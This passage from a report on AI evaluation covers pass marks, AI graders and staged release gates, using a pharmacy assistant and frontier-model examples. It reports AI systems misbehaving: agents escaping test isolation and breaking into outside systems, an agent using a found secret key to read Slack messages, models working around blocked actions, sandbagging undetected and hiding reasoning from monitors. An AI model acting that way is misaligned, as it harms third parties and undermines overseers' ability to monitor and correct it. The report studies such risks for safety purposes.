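NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider set of similar questions that customers might ask. The chain needs the second, which is less certain because the estimate depends on which questions the testers happened to choose. NIST also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about logical fallacies, but they were more likely to get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next when it was about fallacies.

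Consistent and occasional failures need different remedies. If the assistant always fails on questions about one syrup, an engineer can look for a bad leaflet or a faulty search. If it fails on a question one time in 50, the chain may need a safeguard that checks every answer. A sensible plan is to spend most of the budget on new questions and repeat a few hundred of them to see how much the answers vary.

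Long conversations raise the same problem. The lidar study counts a recorded sequence as a single unit if the test treats it as one independent draw. A simulated chat with 20 replies should likewise count once in the rule of three, because a misunderstanding in the second reply can affect all the later ones.

The failure rate also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose 2,500 test questions mention one medicine and 500 mention two, and the assistant fails on one of the first group and two of the second. The raw failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If real questions are split evenly between the two groups, weighting the groups equally gives an expected failure rate of 2.2 in 1,000 in live use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends this kind of reweighting when existing test cases don't match expected use. The chain can get the real mix from its staff trial or from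 a log of questions at the counter.

Testers can also use the clustering of failures to save work. Kim and colleagues tested random versions of a problem, noted which ones the model got wrong, and then drew more questions from the regions where failures were common. To avoid exaggerating the overall failure rate, they gave less weight to failures on questions that their method had made more likely to appear. In the best case, the method needed about 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling for an equally precise estimate. It suits dose questions, which combine a product, a strength, an age and a weight. But the study used maths problems with known answers and three fairly small models. The rule of three also doesn't apply to questions chosen this way.

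The pass mark should be more precise than "99.9% accurate", because models above that level can still have different failure rates. In the same study, two such models had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on one problem, which would be about 25 and 61 failures in 100,000 questions.

### Held-out questions and retesting

Held-out questions are test questions that the people building the system never see. If engineers can read them, they may fix the answers one by one, perhaps by adding an instruction about paracetamol for two-year-olds. The score then rises much faster than the system improves. A model supplier can cause the same problem by accidentally including the questions in its training data. In July 2026 NIST announced a testing programme that keeps its data from developers for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

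At the pharmacy, someone outside the product team should keep the held-out questions and run the test. If an engineer needs to see a failed question to find the fault, the chain should move that question to the set it reruns after every change and add a new one to the held-out set.

Using fresh questions doesn't prevent a team from retesting until the system passes. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one 3,000-question test. If the team runs five such tests on fresh questions without changing the system, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the team then reports only the fifth test, the approver gets a real result but is given too much confidence in it. This mostly affects systems near the limit. A system that fails twice as often as the limit allows would have only about a 1% chance of passing at least one of the five tests.

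Retesting after a genuine fix is reasonable. The chain can plan for it by setting the number of attempts at the start and dividing the 5% between them. With five attempts at 1% each, every test needs about 4,600 questions without a failure. The register keeps old results beside new ones, and if nothing was changed between two attempts, the earlier failure still counts.

### Using AI to mark the answers

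A pharmacist who spends two minutes on each reply would need 100 hours to mark 3,000 replies. Testing the whole system against its limit of 1 in 18,000 would take about 54,000 questions and 1,800 hours of marking, roughly a year's work. Organisations therefore often use a language model to mark replies.

The chain should first see how much of the scoring it can do without an AI model. For instance, an ordinary program can compare a dose with the maximum in the leaflet. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that automation can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can easily score. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), advises testers to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

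A grader can make two kinds of mistake: it can miss a bad answer or flag a good one. Feng and colleagues adjust the pass mark for both:

adjusted limit = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × original limit

If the grader misses 10% of dangerous doses and raises no false alarms, a limit of 1 in 1,000 becomes 0.9 in 1,000. The rule of three then requires about 3,330 questions, a modest increase from 3,000.

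False alarms increase the number of questions needed far more than misses do. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a perfect assistant would receive 10 flags per 1,000 answers and one at the limit would receive about 10.9. Telling them apart takes so many questions that, even with 37,000, a perfect assistant would have only an even chance of passing. The chain can avoid this by asking a pharmacist to review every flag. A test of 3,330 questions would produce around 33 false alarms, which would take about an hour to review. Pharmacists can't review the misses in the same way, because nobody knows which answers the grader missed.

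To estimate how many mistakes the grader misses, the chain gives it answers that pharmacists have already marked. A random sample won't contain enough bad answers, since 1,000 answers from a system at the limit would include about one. The chain needs perhaps 100 known mistakes from earlier versions. If the grader catches 90 of them, its true catch rate could be as low as about 84%, so the test should have around 3,570 questions. Invented mistakes are easier to get, but they are often more obvious than real ones and can make the grader look better than it is.

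For more common failures, the chain can correct the score itself. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula:

true accuracy = (raw score + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *q*₀ is the share of bad answers that the grader rejects and *q*₁ is the share of good answers that it accepts. If the grader rejects 70% of bad answers and accepts 90% of good ones, a raw score of 60% means a true accuracy of 50%, and a raw score of 84% means 90%. Raw scores are therefore too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones, which can hide much of the difference between two versions. The chain should measure both rates separately in English and Polish, because a grader that is stricter in one language could create a false fairness gap or conceal a real one.

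In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, narrowing the corrected score to a range of ten percentage points took about 200 human-marked answers. That range might be narrow enough to spot a bad draft of the instructions, but it is far too wide to check a limit of 1 in 1,000.

Human markers make mistakes too. If pharmacists overlook some dangerous doses and the grader overlooks the same ones, the grader will appear to have caught everything. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for human error when its rates are known, but the correction assumes that, for any given true answer, the human and the grader make errors independently. Having two pharmacists mark the answers separately would be a safer start.

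### How AI graders are biased

Recent evidence suggests that graders make systematic errors. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked those same answers, by 1.22 places on average and by almost three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences in answer quality can't explain this gap, because it compares rankings of the same answers.

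The obvious remedies did little to reduce the bias. Without a scoring guide, the bias averaged 1.26 places. Naming the author of each answer reduced it slightly, so the models were probably responding more to style or familiar reasoning than to a name. Answers twice as long also ranked 1.31 places higher, after the researchers allowed for the question, the grader and the model that wrote the answer.

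The pharmacy chain can't use these figures to predict how many dangerous doses a grader will miss. The doctors' review was unfinished, so nobody yet knows which rankings were medically right. A bias in ranks also may not carry over to pass-or-fail marking. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers more than two places higher than the other models did, but scored them lower than the others did. The chain has to test its own grader in the format it will use. It could add extra, harmless advice to some known bad answers and check whether the grader starts to pass them.

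Choosing a grader from another company is sensible, but it may still make the same mistakes as the model being tested. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as graders also overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grader's own company.

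Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in 15 open models. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors but had little effect on how often both accepted the same false claim. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal activity and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. In their tests, choosing a more accurate grader mattered more than choosing one from a different family. The pharmacy can't rely on that conclusion because its model makes errors much less often, and when errors are that rare, even a slight correlation can account for most of the ones the grader misses.

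Adding graders helps less than you might expect. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built specifically for grading decisions and found that both were wrong on largely the same cases.

It is better to let the grader withhold a verdict on answers it can't judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-marked examples to set how certain the grader must be before it gives a verdict. If the grader is too uncertain, it searches the web, and if that doesn't help, it flags the answer for a person. This limits the error rate among the answers the grader marks. The study left out the flagged answers instead of having people mark them. The pharmacy must have people mark them, because the answers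 a grader can't judge may well include the dangerous ones.

Another check needs no human marks. Gorbett and colleagues give a model two opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If it accepts both, it must be wrong about one. The pharmacy could ask its grader, in separate runs, whether a dose is above the leaflet's maximum and whether the same dose is within the maximum. Contradictions would be a good reason to replace the grader, but their absence would prove little, because a grader can be consistently wrong.

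### Why capability thresholds work differently

A frontier developer can't derive a pass mark from a tolerable number of biological attacks, so it measures what a model is able to do. A low score may understate that ability. When the pharmacy's assistant makes no mistakes on 3,000 representative questions, that is good evidence that it rarely makes them, but a model may fail a set of laboratory problems because the testers asked badly or gave it poor tools. OpenAI treats any one-off measurement of a frontier model's abilities as a lower bound on what it might do in real use, because people keep finding better ways to get results from the same model.

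To bring the lower bound closer to the truth, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. If it plans to release the model's weights, it may also fine-tune the model, as an attacker could. The pharmacy instead tests the settings its customers will get. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which is another reason to distrust a low score.

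OpenAI describes its capability thresholds in words. For biological and chemical risk, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give meaningful help that lets someone with basic training create a known threat. No automated test measures that directly, so the company uses tests of related skills and sets "indicative thresholds" for them in advance. A score above an indicative threshold suggests that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The scores go into the Capabilities Report, and the company's Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert red teaming, outside evaluators or experiments in a biology laboratory.

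An indicative threshold therefore differs from the pharmacy's pass mark in that OpenAI makes the final judgement on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. The OpenAI governance framework of May 2026 explains that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score on them does not prove that the model has it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company couldn't rule this out.

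That is the right way to handle doubt, and it resembles the pharmacy's rule that a system fails until the evidence shows otherwise. But it is hard to reconcile with the lower-bound rule. If better tools could raise a score later, a result just below the indicative threshold rules out very little. Suppose a developer starts to worry at 60% on a set of laboratory problems, and a model scores 55%. A new tool that adds six points would raise the same model to 61% without further training. The developer needs to set its indicative threshold well below the level that worries it, and test again when the tools improve.

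Judging all the evidence together also lets a developer explain away a score it dislikes. Experts may have good reasons to discount a score, such as a faulty question set or leaked answers. The developer can limit the temptation to make excuses by writing down before the test, in the same document as the indicative threshold, which findings from a deep dive would justify overruling the score.

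## What to test at each stage, from training to public release

Besides setting a pass mark, somebody has to decide when to run the test. A test just before public release comes too late to prevent harm that happens earlier. By then, a frontier model may have spent months running code on the developer's computers, and employees may have given it access to their files. Developers therefore need gates well before release, at the points where a model gains new abilities, new access or new users.

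OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's development and release into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. The table below splits external deployment into three gates because a developer can release a model to a few people first.

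| Stage | Question | Evidence | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Can the model reach anything outside its test environment, and would anyone notice? | Attempts to break out, monitoring alerts, timed shutdowns, early capability tests | Security and safety staff |
| Before internal use | Does the model respect limits when it can touch real systems? | Alignment tests, simulated office work, checks on whether monitoring still works | Safety staff outside the team that wants to use the model |
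| Before external release | Can users get dangerous help, and do the safeguards stop them? | Full capability tests, red teaming, alerts from internal use | A senior safety group, with outside testers |
| Limited release | Do the safeguards stop misuse without blocking too much legitimate work? | Confirmed misuse, false alarms, testers' reports | The group that set the conditions for wider access |
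| General release | Do the results hold for far more people and uses? | Live monitoring, investigations, complaints | Risk owners, who report to the approver |

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can examine decisions at any stage, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A smaller developer may not have such a group, but it can still choose reviewers who don't need the model for their own work.

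### How testing became a risk

In July 2026, a safety evaluation caused the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of internal models, with reduced safeguards so that it could see everything they could do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. But they got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems.

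日本時事新聞 reports that the main model involved was a research model OpenAI never planned to release. Its agents were supposed to work separately, but they used a shared internal service to exchange messages and reach the internet. The first visible sign of trouble, in that account, was an outage rather than an alert. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot", and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations.

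A check before public release could not have prevented this, because the model was never going to reach that stage. OpenAI believes from later testing that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the attack, but the research environment lacked that protection.

The incident also showed that accurate testing can conflict with safe testing. Removing a model's refusals, for example, gives a more accurate result but makes the test more dangerous if the isolation fails. Very hard tasks add to the danger, because a model that can't solve one legitimately may look for another way to get the answer.

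After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) from Rep. Lieu's office. Hiring an outside tester can therefore move the risk to another company's computers without reducing it.

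A developer that runs such tests should give them their own entry in the risk register. An invented one might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An agent under evaluation breaks into a system outside the test |
| Who is harmed | The system's owners, and people whose data it holds |
| Owner | The head of evaluations, who can cancel any run |
| Safeguards | No internet access, live monitoring, and a shutdown that doesn't depend on the test's own code |
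| Linked tests | Attempts to escape from the environment before the evaluation starts, and a timed shutdown drill |
| Date for review | Before any test with new tools, weaker safeguards or a new contractor |

### During training

A model in training hasn't finished its safety training or passed a release review. Researchers may also run it on a much larger scale than customers do. OpenAI gives the example of a team of 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. Training also produces huge numbers of actions that nobody reads individually.

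OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring to prevent harm at this stage, because it does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone (training a model to behave as its developer intends). It combines the two because the July incident showed that isolated environments could not contain highly capable models by themselves, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company now trains frontier models without internet access behind three layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system calls security staff and stops the job automatically. A central control can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a command, even if the researcher's own program has no off switch.

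A failure on 20 September showed that these controls need testing under realistic conditions. An agent working on a training task used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began examining it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

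OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month before that failure, had promised a faster response. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. A 35-second shutdown is of little use if people take hours to decide on it, so a drill should time the whole sequence, from the model's first forbidden action to its last.

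OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but concedes that it will be hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

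Capability tests are also needed during training, because a model can become dangerous before anyone plans its release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and also during development if it reaches "Critical".

This rule affected GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on recent evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

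OpenAI had already paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It kept larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer, and restarted the main run on 28 August under new requirements.

Acting on a doubt was right, but the doubt arose late. Astra was already in training in July, so it may have had Critical abilities for weeks under weaker controls. A developer can shorten that period by running a short set of capability tests on each saved version of a model, and the full set whenever a score jumps or approaches an indicative threshold.

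### Before internal use

When OpenAI's employees start using a model outside the isolated environment, the model can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Even without an attacker, a model that pursues an ordinary task too aggressively could delete data or send confidential files to the wrong place.

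For Astra, OpenAI introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which a model must pass before staff can use it. Astra then went through a period of restricted use before becoming widely available inside the company as a coding agent. The system card includes tests of behaviour relevant to approving internal use. The first three results below are from runs at the models' highest reasoning setting.

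| Unwanted behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retries or gets around an action that an automated safety check has blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way round another barrier, such as an "access denied" error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted, off-limits target during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unwanted outcome in office software, with instructions about when to ask permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |

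Astra did better on every test, but its results vary too much for one overall alignment score to be useful. A developer might tolerate some persistence after a low-stakes error message but require zero attacks on outside systems. The developer should also treat a result of zero attacks cautiously, because the hacking test used only two planted targets and Astra did attack targets outside its assignment in a different simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute.

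Fixed tests mainly cover failures that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines them with monitoring during training and deployment, and with adversarial auditing, which stress-tests a model's alignment.

Developers also have to check that they can still monitor each new model. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over this reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI still went ahead because Astra did better in its alignment tests, which makes the quality of those tests especially important.

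During internal use, OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models do, especially any transfer of data outside the company. It also applies the filters that its public products use to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The gate is still needed because a model may already have sent data out by the time a monitor raises an alert.

### What the simulation of coding tasks can show

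OpenAI also estimated how Astra would behave when used by its own programmers. It took 54,218 past tasks from employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, kept the earlier conversation in each, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn. Another language model supplied the tools' responses, partly by running code in a reconstructed workspace. OpenAI's monitor then graded any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4.

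| Result in the simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| Severity 3 | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |
| Severity 4 | None | None |
| Reasoning that mentioned a possible evaluation | 2.8% of tasks | 9.6% of tasks |

Severity 3 means a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. In one case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret key and used it without permission to read Slack messages. Severity 4 means the behaviour appears to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

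The fall from 73 flags to 34 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the flags are independent, the 95% range for the reduction is roughly 30% to 70%. The absence of severity-4 flags in 54,218 tasks does not rule out such cases in future tasks. Even if the monitor misses none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 18,000 tasks, or about 55 cases in a million similar tasks.

The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI showed a model a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's greater awareness of evaluation is still a concern. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, Astra had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags. Openly expressed suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but unwritten suspicion might.

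A bigger weakness is that the monitor judges misalignment from the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may flag fewer cases even when the behaviour is just as bad. OpenAI accepted weaker monitoring because the alignment results were better, but this particular result depends on the monitoring. Tests that check actions, such as whether Astra attacked the planted target, are better evidence. OpenAI could also have people examine a sample of unflagged tasks from both models without reading the reasoning.

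The simulation replaced only the last turn of each task, so it couldn't show how small departures build up over a long job. It also didn't recreate the conditions of the July incident, in which many agents communicated while attempting very hard hacking problems. Astra received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, an increase that isn't visible in the totals. OpenAI treats the exercise as a guide to internal risk rather than a direct measure of safety among outside users, and the evidence supports only that limited use.

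### Before external release

Public release exposes the model to people who want to misuse it and to a far wider range of ordinary requests. The developer needs to know the most serious harm the model could help someone cause, and how well the safeguards work against users determined to get around them.

In OpenAI's hacking tests, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found and used previously unknown flaws. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

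The safeguards had to cover malicious users as well as unauthorised actions by the model. In tests with prompts designed to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time, so refusal training can't be the only barrier. OpenAI also adds filters, investigates suspicious accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers high-risk.

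Before releasing its most capable models, OpenAI also has outside organisations test them, and it checks alerts from internal use for changes in the models' behaviour. Other developers could easily adopt this review. Months of real work by employees may reveal failures that no test covered.

A model can pass this gate only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimise" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI concluded that Astra's did, although it later withheld a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests. Whether safeguards meet this standard is largely a matter of judgement unless the developer has decided in advance which results would prevent release.

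### Limited and general release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but restricted its most advanced cybersecurity functions. At first, only a small group of "alpha testers" had full access to them, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI planned to monitor the model's performance in this group, then widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work.

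Limited release suits abilities that help both defenders and attackers. Defenders get time to find and repair flaws while fewer potential attackers can use the model. The developer also learns how often its safeguards interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI expected its safeguards to do so more often than it would like, including in tasks with no obvious connection to security.

Trusted testers provide much less evidence about misuse, because the developer chose them for being unlikely to attempt it. A month without incidents among infrastructure companies is little evidence of what criminals would do with the same access. Before widening access, the developer should repeat its attack tests in the exact configuration that the next group will receive.

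OpenAI said that before expansion it had to be confident that Astra had "the right calibration" and could help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse. Nobody outside the company can check whether it has met that condition. A clearer condition would set a maximum share of legitimate tasks that the safeguards may block, specify which attack tests to repeat, and require an explanation for every confirmed case of misuse.

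General release mainly adds scale, so rare failures happen regularly. Some misuse shows up only when investigators compare several accounts. OpenAI extended monitoring for misaligned actions to all outside use of Astra with tools. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be asked to review the action, but in products built directly on the model, the task stops. Deployers need to know this because their customers could see a task end without warning. Monitoring after release can also lead a developer to withdraw functions or reopen its approval.

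### Early gates and late gates

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes the main argument for testing early, that tests before public release do nothing to catch a model misbehaving in training or internal use. METR was concerned about agents that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company's control. The July incident differed in its details, but it proved METR right that testing just before public release can be too late. The case for spending less on the early gates and concentrating on the one before public release is that the model is nearly finished by then, so the results describe what customers will get. Results from an unfinished model may be invalidated by the next round of training.

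Early preparation can also save work. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk management before the final training run to minimise the burden later. A developer that has already built isolated environments and agreed on its thresholds can act on a worrying result immediately. In August 2026, OpenAI had to pause a significant number of research jobs while it moved them to more secure environments.

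Monitoring and pausing still place a considerable burden on developers. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and its pauses delayed Astra by several weeks. A developer that pauses also risks falling behind competitors that don't, which makes a promise to pause hard to keep. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the elements that developers' policies share. But in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training, as Axios notes in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

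On balance, the early gates are worthwhile for the most capable models. No late test can undo a break-in during training, and 20% is modest compared with weeks of stopped work. Applying every control to every small experiment would be wasteful, though. A sensible rule is to require new evidence whenever a model gains access to something new, such as the internet, company files or the public, and to base the amount of evidence on what the model could do with that access. The late gates are still necessary because the finished model will differ from the one that passed the early tests.

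### The gates for a deployer

The pharmacy chain doesn't train a model, so its first gate comes when it has parts to connect.

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Does each part do its job? | Leaflets found, questions caught by the filter, attempts to get past the login | Engineers and the risk owner |
| Whole-system tests | Does a customer's question lead to a safe answer on the screen? | Results against the pass marks, for one exact version | The chief pharmacist and someone outside the product team |
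| Red teaming | How can people make the system fail? | Successful attacks, fixes and retests | The head of security and the risk owners |
| Pilot | Do customers and staff use it as expected? | Types of question, waiting times, reviewed answers, complaints | Risk owners and the approver |
| Staged rollout | Does it stay safe as use grows? | The pilot's measures at each step, and a rehearsed rollback | The approver |

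Component tests take little effort to run and make faults easy to locate. If the search returns the wrong leaflet for a children's syrup, an engineer can fix the fault before anyone spends hours marking answers. Testing should stop at this stage if a component that protects against severe harm, such as the filter, misses its own pass mark.

Problems between components appear only in tests of the whole system. For example, the filter may correctly send a question to a pharmacist at two in the morning, when none is working. Testers should try that case, a long answer that pushes its warning off a phone screen, and a failure of the supplier's model halfway through a chat. They should use a test copy of the system with invented customers. Otherwise, a test of the email function could send messages to real people, and hundreds of simulated questions could delay a parent who needs a pharmacist.

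Red teaming comes before the pilot so that successful attacks don't harm customers. The chain shouldn't start the pilot while anyone can still obtain a lethal dose or another person's purchases. After each fix, testers repeat the successful attack in several forms, because an instruction that blocks one wording may not block others.

In the pilot, the chain might offer the assistant to a random 5% of website visitors rather than to volunteers, who would be easier to recruit but may be unusually careful or comfortable with technology. This would bring about 5,000 questions a month, including around 150 about children's doses. By the rule of three, 150 safe answers would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 50. The chain's limit for the whole system is 1 in 18,000, so a good pilot can't make up for a missing or failed test.

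A pilot is better at checking the assumptions behind those tests. Suppose 300 of the 5,000 questions concern children's doses, instead of the expected 150. At full release, the chain would then receive 6,000 such questions a month, and its estimate of dangerous answers would rise from two a year to about four, which is above the limit of two. The chain would have to improve the system or ask the approver to reconsider the limit.

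If the pilot goes well, the chain can extend the assistant to 25% of visitors and then to everyone. Suppose an unnoticed fault lets through a dangerous answer to one in every 100 questions about children's doses. At full release, about seven dangerous answers would reach parents in a week. At 5% of visitors, the expected number would be 0.35, or about a 30% chance of at least one.

A small rollout also produces fewer failures, which makes faults harder to notice. During the first month, pharmacists should therefore read all 150 or so answers about children's doses on the day the assistant gives them. At two minutes each, that takes five hours. If one in 100 answers is dangerous, they have about a 78% chance of finding at least one.

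The chain needs a rollback plan before the first customer arrives. Any of these events could trigger it:

- a customer receives a dose above the leaflet's maximum
- the assistant reveals a purchase without a login
- customers wait more than ten minutes for a pharmacist during opening hours
- the share of questions that the filter sends to pharmacists suddenly falls by a third.

Whoever is on duty should be able to switch the assistant off without asking permission, and the chain could reasonably copy OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unresolved alerts. Only the approver should authorize switching it back on. A first release has no earlier version to restore, so customers should see a pharmacist's phone number while the assistant is off. For later releases, the chain should keep the last approved version ready to run and check that the supplier still offers the model that version uses.

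If the assistant has been telling parents the wrong dose of a syrup for three days, switching it off isn't enough. Someone also has to find the affected chats and contact those parents, which is impossible if they used the website anonymously. During the pilot, the chain could ask for a phone number before discussing a child's dose, and delete the number after a week.

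## How to check the evidence independently

Validating a test means finding out whether its result supports the conclusion somebody has drawn from it. Suppose the pharmacy chain's product team reports that version 0.5 gave no dangerous answers to 3,000 new questions about children's doses, which would meet the chain's limit for the model. A second person could run the same questions, get the same result and still miss the main problem, which is that every question stated the child's exact age and weight. Many parents will leave those out and just ask how much syrup to give their little boy.

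### What a validator asks

Most of the ways in which a correct result can mislead an approver fall under five questions.

| Question | What the pharmacy's validator does |
|---|---|
| Does the test measure the stated risk? | Compares the test questions with real ones from the counter and the staff trial |
| Was the released version the one tested? | Compares the version number in the results with the one the live system reports |
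| Did the testers use the strongest settings? | Checks that they tried long chats, bad spelling and the night-time hand-over; for a dangerous ability, checks that they removed refusals and used the best tools |
| Did anyone leave out failures? | Compares the number of reported answers with the supplier's usage log |
| Would the conclusion survive a different reasonable method? | Has another pharmacist mark the answers, and reweights the questions to match expected use |

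METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, found problems related to several of these questions in a single document. In that report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey had too few respondents and too coarse a set of answers to show much about overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative, and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the report.

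People can also leave out failures without meaning to. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and disclosed three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material for an outside check by METR, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

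Checking the pharmacy's usage log is an easy way to find missing results. If the team reports 3,000 answers and the supplier charged for 9,000, the team may have run the whole test three times and reported only the run that passed. There may be an innocent explanation for the other 6,000 answers, but the validator needs to see them.

Slipping 20 answers with known mistakes into the set before the pharmacists mark it is a better check than re-marking a random sample afterwards. If the pharmacists catch all 20, the validator can be 95% confident that they catch at least 86% of similar mistakes. A random sample can easily miss rare errors. If the pharmacists overlooked three dangerous doses among 3,000 answers, a validator who re-marks 300 of them has only a 27% chance of seeing even one.

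Two competent teams can agree on the facts but disagree about what they mean. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic and the institute both found it the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed on whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they noticed the test. No validator can yet settle such disputes reliably, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

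### Who should do the checking

An organisation can give this work to a separate internal team, to its internal auditors or to outsiders.

| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Speed |
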